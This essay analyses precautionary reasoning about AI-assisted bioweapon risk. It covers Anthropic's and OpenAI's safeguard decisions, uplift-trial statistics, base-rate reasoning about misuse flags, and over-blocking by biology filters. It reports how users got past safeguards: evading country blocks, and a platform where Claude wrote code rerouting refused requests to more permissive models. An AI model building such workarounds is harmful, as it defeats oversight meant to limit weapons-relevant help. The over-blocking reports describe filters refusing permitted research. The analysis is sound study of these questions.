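The worst result of adding iron is a dead lake and sick animals, so maximin recommends doing nothing. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances. Doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse than that best result, while adding iron could turn out at most 5 points worse, so minimax regret recommends adding iron. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice. Supporters of minimax regret reply that their rule gives some weight to lost benefits.

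A filter on an AI model is like the iron. An attacker may get around it, not need AI at all, or turn to another company's model. Anthropic reported in September 2026, for example, that the developer of a platform serving virologists had begun using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The worst outcome with a filter is therefore an epidemic plus some obstructed research, which is slightly worse than the worst outcome without one, so strict maximin favors leaving the filter off.

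The case for the filter has to be that it makes an epidemic less likely, which relies on the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a better basis for precaution. People may focus on worst cases because they dislike unknown odds, or because they think bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the odds are known. The paper defends the second reason as the better one, and allows for versions that give the worst case more attention without considering it alone. On that view, a developer can favour a filter that reduces the chance of an epidemic by a third, although the worst case remains possible.

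### When every option carries a risk

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle. In *Precautions & nature*, he allows that governments may be justified in controlling low-level exposure to carcinogens even without a definite link to illness. He objects to the strong form because he considers it paralysing. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to suffer from the disease. A rule against unproven risks would therefore forbid both approving the drug and rejecting it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks in a situation.

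Daniel Steel, a philosopher who defends the principle, replies that a precaution must be proportionate, which he says requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the standard of evidence and harm used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. If a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out both the drug and the ban, the standard is too low, and the decision-maker should raise it, perhaps by requiring a mechanism that scientists find plausible. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

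A narrow filter on biological weapons information passes the consistency test fairly easily. AI assistance could plausibly lead to an epidemic, while the filter could cause a comparable disaster only if vital medical research depended on the blocked answers and the scientists doing it had no other source and no way to obtain an exemption. A ban on all advanced help with biology is much harder to defend, because slower medical progress could plausibly cause deaths on a similar scale. When both options could plausibly end in catastrophe, no version of the principle is usable under Steel's test, and someone has to compare the sizes and likelihoods of the two dangers.

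### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied this kind of reasoning in May 2025. It explained that its policy required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it. This is a rule-out standard, which means precautions apply unless evidence shows that a model is below a danger threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

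Anthropic's most direct evidence was a planning trial described in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (a 1.70-fold uplift), and people with the stronger Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% (a 2.53-fold uplift).

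Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable, and that fivefold or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but the company said the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger. Sonnet 4 did not reach the threshold.

The small groups help explain the difference. Anthropic reported margins of 13 percentage points on the scores for the control and Opus groups, and 11 for Sonnet. If those margins describe the spread among individuals, and each group had nine people, the 95% range is about 1.8-fold to 3.6-fold for Opus 4 and about 1.2-fold to 2.5-fold for Sonnet 4, which is below the 2.8 line. But if the margins describe uncertainty in the averages themselves, both ranges are much wider, and the trial alone could not have shown that Sonnet 4 was below the line either.

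Other tests of Opus 4 gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72%, allowing five attempts |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17, one fewer than the previous model |
| Virology troubleshooting with images | Matching experts' average of 22.1% | Higher, but so was the previous model |
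| Conversations with biosecurity specialists | Their overall judgement | Substantially more risk at some stages, with critical errors remaining |

Every participant's plan in the trial contained critical failures. But Opus 4 scored above the line meant to indicate danger on one of the virology tasks. Anthropic concluded only that it could not confidently say the model was below the threshold.

Besides responding to the test results, Anthropic wanted to have the safeguards ready and to practise using them. For that reason it had decided, after releasing its previous model, to protect the next one more strongly even if it had not yet established the need. The company aimed the new filters at a narrow range of information about biological weapons and offered exemptions to vetted researchers, which reduced the disruption to science. It also tightened security against theft of the model, and said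 it might return to the older protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

Four months later, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) placed the danger "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios". It acknowledged that the company's staff disagreed about the size of the risk and whether anyone could estimate it meaningfully. So the decision expressed concern about a severe outcome without any claim that it was likely.

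In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models, including Opus 4, to be "well below" the threshold for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Its precautionary decision in May 2025 was about users with basic training, who may benefit a great deal from a model's explanation of what every virologist already knows. The company had already judged in 2025 that Opus 4 was unlikely to help experts much, and had ruled out the need for the next level of protection. The 2026 statement leaves open whether the model could have helped a beginner, so it does not show that the earlier precaution was a false alarm.

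Anthropic said it could no longer give the same assurance about its newest models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of biology. These wider restrictions make the fourth premise harder to satisfy.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run software for its user. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI decided to treat the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which was its threshold for that rating.

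OpenAI argued that its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model past it. The tests showed modest progress at most. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, but it answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven specialists who each spent three to five hours with it thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

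None of this measured uplift by comparing people with and without the system. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that month and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that a release without comprehensive safeguards would still have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI then used almost identical wording to explain its treatment of GPT-5.

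The company accepted that its filters would sometimes block harmless work. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, its second-stage monitor caught 84% of the content it was meant to stop, but about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. That share could be quite different in ordinary use, where conversations contain fewer borderline cases and far fewer dangerous ones.

### Who should have to prove what

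The burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for Opus 4. The model's 2.53-fold uplift was well short of Anthropic's fivefold threshold, so if critics had needed to prove danger, Anthropic could have released it with the older protections. Because the company had to show that the model was safe, it applied stronger protections instead.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biorisk tests used by eight AI developers. They found low scores reassuring but high scores ambiguous, because most of the tests leave out hands-on skill and laboratory access.

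They also noticed a problem with the thresholds in Anthropic's planning trial. The control group scored 25%, so five times that score would be 125%, and the alternative threshold, a rise of 80 percentage points, would require 105%. If scores were capped at 100%, Anthropic could have used the trial to clear a model or leave it in doubt, but not to establish that it was dangerous.

Ho and Berg nevertheless thought the company largely justified in activating the protections. The tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they made this plausible enough that the company could not rule it out. Ho and Berg were more worried about secrecy. Outsiders could not see how developers graded many of their tests, and a company that wants to avoid burdensome safeguards has a reason to test too little.

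An anonymous biologist made a stronger objection in June 2026, after Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 to comply with the government's export controls. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, the biologist argues that all technology is dual use and that the burden of proof falls on those who say a particular product is dangerous enough to need strong regulation. Because companies generally build products to satisfy customers, the biologist says, society should strongly presume that those products are not weapons. The biologist adds that AI improves gradually, which leaves time to respond to real evidence. The biologist also complains that Fable 5's safeguards blocked even simple biology questions, and warns that similar rules for every model could obstruct research that might save millions of lives.

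The biologist also asks why anyone should trust tests that only a small circle can inspect. Anthropic had released one biology benchmark, which was not about weapons, and the biologist reports finding several apparent errors in it within an hour. One question asked which human organ a set of data came from, but the genes appeared to come from a mouse. These errors weaken the case for taking the secret tests on trust, though they do not show that those tests are bad.

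The presumption in favour of new products makes sense when courts and recalls can deal with the damage afterwards, but it is much weaker when the first clear proof of danger could be an epidemic. Gradual improvement in AI models helps only if someone measures it quickly enough, and laboratory trials have not kept up with new models. Outsiders would find it very hard to prove danger anyway, because the developer controls the unrestricted model and most of the test results.

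It is therefore reasonable to ask the developer to show that a model is safe enough to release without extra protections. But anyone who wants a restriction should have to show that it would work and what drawbacks it would have, since a plausible danger is not evidence of either. The biologist's argument is strongest on this point. A government that wants to impose Fable 5's filters on every developer should give the public more evidence than Anthropic's own test results.

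### What could lift a precaution

A rule-out standard can be hard to meet. Developers can clear a model by showing that it fails at tasks necessary for causing harm, but models fail fewer tests each year. Ho and Berg found that scores on most public biology benchmarks were already close to the maximum in mid-2025. A developer can therefore lose the ability to rule out a danger even if the danger has not grown.

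Adding more tests can make a developer more likely to restrict a harmless model. Suppose a harmless model has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests. Its chance of passing all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so a developer that required a pass on every test would restrict almost half of all harmless models. Anthropic weighs its results together, which avoids this problem but makes it difficult for outsiders to predict what would change the company's decision.

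Laboratory trials could provide better evidence if developers agree beforehand on how to interpret the results. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company found no uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, which it took as a sign that inexperience might be a weaker barrier than many had thought. That is a fair reading of a tiny study, but if both uplift and success without AI are reasons for concern, only a trial in which nearly everyone fails would be reassuring.

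Active Site's much larger trial came close to that. Its participants could use Opus 4, and the top of its 95% range was 2.62-fold, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Taken literally, this result would put mid-2025 models within the acceptable range for novices. But with so few successes in either group, a cautious company could reasonably ask for more evidence.

A developer can also drop or relax a precaution without ruling out the danger if one of the argument's other premises fails. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, a filter may no longer reduce the risk enough to justify its drawbacks. If companies that sell synthetic DNA check every order reliably, an attacker may be unable to use the model's advice. And if a filter blocks important vaccine research, the developer should narrow it or give more scientists access.

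The developer could say in advance what result would be enough to rule out the danger. Anthropic's 2.8-fold uplift threshold was not enough, because Opus 4's uplift was below it and the company still could not clear the model. A usable rule might require the whole 95% range of the uplift estimate to lie below 2.8. If the true uplift were 2.53-fold and individual scores varied by 13 points, a trial would need about 120 people in each group to meet that rule, compared with the eight to ten that Anthropic used.

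## Judging intent when the same research can heal or harm

A developer that knows what its model can do still has to judge what a particular user wants to do with it. Anthropic faced this question in five cases it found between December 2025 and August 2026, in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It described the cases in a report of 10 September 2026, and knew of no other private company that had published evidence of this kind.

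Anthropic banned the accounts but did not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them might put them in danger. In every case, someone had bypassed the controls that stop people in certain countries from using Claude.

### What the scientists asked for

The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, so that it would spread more easily and better escape the immune system. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. It can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic was especially concerned because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military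 research institute. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that Anthropic did not know whether anyone planned to turn the results into a weapon (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to American models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The company closed the accounts and alerted government authorities and other AI developers, but the platform's operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology requests to other companies' models. The developer had presented this work as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also edited documents from the chikungunya project, which led Anthropic to infer that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Gounder notes that Anthropic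 did not say which other model received the blocked requests, or whether it answered them.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the airways. Such viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, though they do not yet spread efficiently between people. The work had much the same possible benefits and dangers as Ron Fouchier's ferret experiments. Details in the researcher's data suggested the group probably had the viruses in its laboratory.

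Claude helped this researcher design studies, analyse data and edit text. Anthropic says its filters had limited the work to two of its weakest models, and it judged most of the help clerical. The researcher worked at a credible institution, and the plan seemed to be at a very early stage. Anthropic's account leaves open whether anyone later made the altered viruses and why they would have wanted them.

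The third case concerned orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The applicant proposed to identify genes that these viruses use to shut down an immune defence, and to confirm that removing one of these genes weakens the virus in mice. The filters did not flag the request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen it. The request came through a reseller's account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the account's other activity could not be used to judge this applicant's intent.

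The last two cases involved toxins, which can poison people but cannot spread between them. One researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and software to optimise compounds based on them. The stated goal was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue also contained starting points for compounds that paralyse. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep its descriptions of some of them vague in progress reports. Anthropic did not explain who the researcher was hiding the details from, and nothing it published shows that either researcher wanted a weapon.

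Claude helped with nearly all of the toxin work. Anthropic had designed the relevant filter to keep information about known weapons from novices, not to assess experts' research on new compounds. In May, Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from a country where the company does not offer it. Enforcing that rule is much easier than judging motives, so the bans are not evidence that Anthropic had reached a conclusion about the researchers' intent.

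None of the biology cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). The same article quotes Anthropic as saying it chose "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had found, so the five cases are a poor guide to how common such work is. In a broader search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company did not say how many, and we can learn little about a researcher from the dual-use potential of the research.

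Other companies' users may be doing similar work unseen. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and making them public, but said it had done both voluntarily.

### Rival explanations

Experts who read the report disagreed about what Anthropic had found. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, reviewed it before publication and told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, also saw it early. She said the findings were real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build dangerous pathogens.

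Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Studying the pathogens is not suspicious in itself, because they already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health there. Military involvement is not suspicious in itself either, since the American armed forces also fund research on infectious diseases that endanger their troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the project's funding, and other evidence that the country had an active programme.

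The experts also differed over the false accounts and hidden connections. Koblentz accepted that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme. But scientists may simply want the most powerful tools for their research and careers, and those in blocked countries can get Claude only by evading the block. Another specialist, who asked Gounder for anonymity, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the help their American and European colleagues already had.

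Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. He may have drawn on knowledge from his years in government, but the published evidence does not show that any of the five scientists develops weapons. His argument about their countries is stronger. He says Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons, and a 2026 American intelligence assessment also concluded that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. If that is right, some of their scientists may well be trying to use leading AI models. This does not show that these five are among them, but Weber's proposal to reserve the most capable biological tools for trusted researchers does not depend on whether they are.

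Even a researcher's sincere explanation may not establish what the research is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head before defecting to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted into an inner circle. A scientist outside that circle could honestly tell a chatbot that the work was for a vaccine. The funding and institutional links on Koblentz's list are therefore likely to be better evidence of a programme's purpose than what its junior staff tell a chatbot.

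### Why most alarms are false

Ill-intentioned users are probably rare, so most of the people flagged by even an accurate filter will mean no harm. The share of all users who are ill-intentioned is called the base rate. Suppose a model has 100,000 users and ten of them want to cause harm. A filter that flags 90% of the ill-intentioned users and 1% of everyone else will flag nine ill-intentioned users and about 1,000 others.

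| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-intentioned users | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |

The filter flags 1,009 people, of whom nine are ill-intentioned. A flag therefore raises the chance that a user is ill-intentioned from one in 10,000 to about one in 112. That may justify a closer look, but anyone who treated the flag as proof would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

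Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer and makes it easy to add further evidence. It works most simply with odds, the number of ill-intentioned people divided by the number of others:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio compares how common the evidence is among ill-intentioned people and among everyone else, so for the filter it is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. Now suppose investigators find a second signal that is 20 times as common among the ill-intentioned, such as a link to an institution with a known weapons programme. The calculation becomes

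(10 ÷ 99,990) × 90 × 20 ≈ 0.18

Odds of 0.18 correspond to a probability of 0.18 ÷ 1.18, or about 15%. If 80% of ill-intentioned people and 4% of the others show the second signal, about 47 of the 1,009 flagged users will show it, seven of them ill-intentioned. Investigators can examine 47 people much more thoroughly than 1,009. But if they examine only those with both signals, they will miss about three of the ten ill-intentioned people, whereas the filter alone missed one.

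The multiplication is valid only if the second signal provides new information. If the filter already reacts to the name of a military institute, investigators who treat the institute as a separate reason for suspicion count the same fact twice.

The base rate itself is a guess, and it has a large effect on the answer.

| Ill-intentioned users among 100,000 | Correct share of the filter's flags | Correct share when the second signal is also present |
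|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 8% | 64% |

Two experts could therefore agree on how suspicious each detail is and still reach opposite conclusions about a scientist. This may partly explain why Weber and Koblentz disagree. Someone who starts by believing that hostile states run large weapons programmes will find the cases much more alarming than someone who starts by considering how many virologists in those countries study local diseases.

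Anthropic's 30-day search covered a much narrower group than all users. If, hypothetically, one of the roughly 35 research efforts served a weapons programme, an effort picked at random from that group would have about a 3% chance of being the one, compared with 0.01% for a user in the example above. A signal that would mean little for an ordinary user could therefore deserve serious attention in that group. But nobody has published evidence that the real number is one, and it could be zero.

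### Signals that everyone shares

A signal helps to identify ill-intentioned people only if other people show it less often. In a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, a weapons scientist has to evade the block to use the model, and so does a cancer researcher. Because every Claude user there shows this signal, its likelihood ratio is 1, and evading the block does not change the odds that a user is ill-intentioned.

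Evasion can still show that a user is probably in a blocked country, which may matter if the country has a weapons programme. But an investigator who has already taken the country into account learns nothing more from the evasion.

Concealment can be weak evidence of weapons work if weapons scientists are more likely than other scientists to hide more than they need to. Suppose 90% of weapons scientists and 60% of other scientists in the country take extra steps to conceal who they are. The likelihood ratio for this extra concealment is 1.5, which would raise a probability of 15% to about 21%. Using Claude could also be evidence against weapons work, because people in a secret weapons programme have a good reason to keep their plans off an American company's computers. Those who do use Claude may therefore be disproportionately ordinary scientists.

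The other warning signs in Anthropic's cases also have ordinary explanations, and their value as evidence depends on facts the company did not have or did not publish.

| Warning sign | Ordinary explanation | What would make it more informative |
|---|---|---|
| The work takes place at a military institute | Armed forces study diseases that threaten their troops | Links between the institute and a known weapons programme |
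| Progress reports describe toxins vaguely | The programme protects unpublished results or follows general secrecy rules | Other projects in the programme name their toxins openly |
| Documents describe changes to a virus as a loss of function | The changes do remove a function | Experiments that show the virus has become more dangerous |
| The compounds resemble export-controlled toxins | Many medicines come from poisons | Tests of the paralysing compounds that serve no medical purpose |

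Koblentz said it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. He was right if he meant that they fall far short of proof. But a sign that is even slightly more common in weapons research than in other work is some evidence of weapons research, and several independent signs can add up, as the second signal did in the example. The cases justify investigating the institutions further, which is a job for governments because they can see funding records and intelligence that an AI company cannot.

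Anthropic argues that people who talk openly about causing harm are usually unsophisticated, while sophisticated bad actors make their requests look beneficial. This is plausible, so a harmless-looking request does little to clear someone. But it isn't a reason for suspicion either, because innocent scientists' requests nearly always look harmless too. A harmless appearance would raise the probability of bad intent only if weapons scientists' requests looked harmless even more often than innocent scientists' requests do. An investigator who treats both dangerous-looking and harmless-looking requests as evidence of bad intent will suspect everyone.

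### The price of Fable 5's biology filters

False alarms can hinder legitimate users even when nobody accuses them of anything. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose this deliberately, because its assessments showed that the model could give a malicious user substantial help not available elsewhere, and perfecting a narrower filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. As with the cybersecurity filter, a less capable model answered the blocked questions, and the user saw a notice. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

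In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking for help with a widely used program he maintains, which measures the activity of genes from sequencing data. He wanted to rewrite it in another programming language, and earlier Claude models had done similar jobs for him without much trouble. Although the request was for help with software, Fable 5's filter immediately rejected his detailed plan and offered him an older model. He eventually completed the rewrite, so the false alarm lost him some time and the use of a better tool.

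The filters also hindered people who work on protection against biological attacks. In early July, mattsbiodefense (2026) reported in the biodefense newsletter *Five Things* that they couldn't get the model to do anything even remotely related to biology, including interpreting the results of a routine method for working out the structure of molecules.

Anthropic announced a narrower filter on 7 August. It had rewritten the rules for which subjects the filter should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the filter on new examples. In its tests, the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms or teach them biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology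 and the design of molecules.

An improvement of this size would still leave most flags wrong in the example of 100,000 users. If the number of flags fell by 85%, from 1,009 to about 151, and the filter still caught the same nine ill-intentioned people, about 6% of its flags would be correct. But the narrower filter might miss some of those nine. Anthropic said it had verified that the new filter would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it published no figure for how often the filter fails to do so. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reduction in false alarms came with more missed threats.

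Anthropic also counts errors differently. It counts a block as a false positive only if the question falls outside the subjects that the filter is meant to cover. If the filter blocks a vaccine researcher's question about virology, it has worked as intended, even though the researcher is harmless. The 85% reduction therefore shows that the filter now covers fewer subjects and identifies them more accurately, but not that it is any better at recognising bad intent.

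A filter may never become much better at judging intent, because some useful research looks exactly like preparation for harm. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the organism that causes the disease. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Anthropic concluded from its toxin cases that a filter cannot both allow the benefits of such work and prevent its harms, because it cannot reliably identify what the user intends.

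Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still advises against using any Fable model, including Fable 5.2, for professional biology research or drug development, though vetted life scientists can apply for separate access. It also explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic may charge users for a biology request even if the filter blocks it before the model responds. The company says it does this to disrupt organised attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives.

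Biology questions blocked on Fable now go to Opus 5, which drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour. Virologists can therefore still get a good deal of help, whether they do legitimate research or work for a weapons programme.

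## How to word a serious but unproven risk

Anthropic could describe what the five scientists had asked Claude to do, but not what they intended. Anyone reporting such a finding needs words that express concern without implying an accusation or a forecast. Intelligence agencies have struggled with this problem since the early Cold War.

In March 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds they had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was surprised, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then put the same question to the colleagues who had approved the wording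 with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

### Scales for probability words

Kent first tried to assign separate odds to 11 phrases, but gave up because the evidence was never good enough to justify such fine distinctions. He settled on five grades, each with a margin, so that "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. He reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He gave the example of a horse race, in which it is possible for any horse to win, however poor its chances. He also wanted no adjectives in front of the word. A writer who calls an event a "serious" possibility suggests odds without stating them.

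Few of Kent's colleagues adopted his scale, but official bodies later introduced their own. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out the scale for American intelligence agencies, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British one. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) provides a scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

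| Kent | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
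| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

An American intelligence analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", and a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Scholars of the precautionary principle use "realistic possibility" for a threat credible enough to justify precautions, but a British intelligence officer could take the phrase to mean a chance of nearly 50%.

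None of the scales works well for rare catastrophes. Luca Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% a year without AI and about 1% with substantial AI help. Both estimates are a "remote chance" on the British scale and "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's, while the American scale has no term for anything below 1%. A sevenfold increase in the risk would therefore not change the wording on the British or IPCC scale. Writers who want readers to notice such an increase have to give the numbers, for instance "from about one in 700 a year to one in 100".

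### Why confidence needs its own sentence

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The rating helps readers judge how easily the assessment could change. If analysts say an attack is unlikely, an official can plan on that basis when their confidence is high, but should keep checking for new evidence when it is low.

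American rules forbid intelligence analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack". Even with this rule, agencies define confidence differently and analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default, according to a 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers.

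The paper also gives an example of a forecast that makes no sense: one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but confidence is low. Weak evidence cannot support near certainty that something will happen, and it cannot easily support near certainty that something won't. A writer who says "there is almost no chance of an AI-assisted epidemic this year, but our confidence is low" should therefore explain why. The statement may be reasonable if epidemics of this kind are rare for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as how few people want to cause one.

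The IPCC bases confidence on the strength of the evidence and the agreement among experts, and warns readers not to treat confidence as a probability. It expects authors to have high confidence before they give the likelihood of a single event. Under that rule, Righetti's estimate would probably appear as a broad range with a confidence rating. Intelligence analysts have less freedom because, as Kent complained, their superiors demand an estimate even when nobody can make one.

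### How readers misread the IPCC's words

Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers follow it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the writers had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, others could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a range of percentages beside each term.

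| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median answer, no numbers in the sentence | Median answer, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences contained no numbers, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. The table of definitions helped only slightly. Adding percentages to the text still left 41% of answers outside the IPCC's ranges, down from 53%. Some of the confusion may come from the wording of the sentences, several of which combined "unlikely" with a later "not". But readers in 24 countries have also interpreted probability words as closer to 50% than intended, and numbers helped them too.

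For rare disasters, this tendency makes the danger seem greater. If a company calls an AI-assisted epidemic "very unlikely" and readers take that to mean one chance in three, they will be more alarmed than the company intended. Kent worried about the opposite mistake. He thought a 30% chance of something important was highly significant, and that calling it "improbable" would make it sound negligible. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that readers may interpret these words differently depending on how bad the outcome is, so results from sentences about heat waves may not apply exactly to epidemics.

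### Five phrases in AI risk statements

No comparable experiment seems to have tested the phrases that AI companies and their critics use most, so the last column below is a judgement about how readers are likely to understand them.

| Phrase | What it asserts | What it leaves open | What readers may hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We cannot rule out that the model helps novices" | Tests have not excluded the danger | How likely the danger is, and how good the tests were | The company knows that its model is dangerous |
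| "The model could enable an attack" | The model has a certain ability, or it may have | Which of the two, and whether anyone would try | An attack is coming |
| "There is no evidence that AI helps" | Nobody has found such evidence | Whether anyone has looked properly | AI does not help |
| "Models are on the cusp of helping novices" | Their ability is close to some threshold | How close, and when they will cross it | Disaster is near |
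| "The model gives meaningful uplift" | People do better with it by more than some chosen amount | Which people, at what task, compared with what | People can now make weapons |

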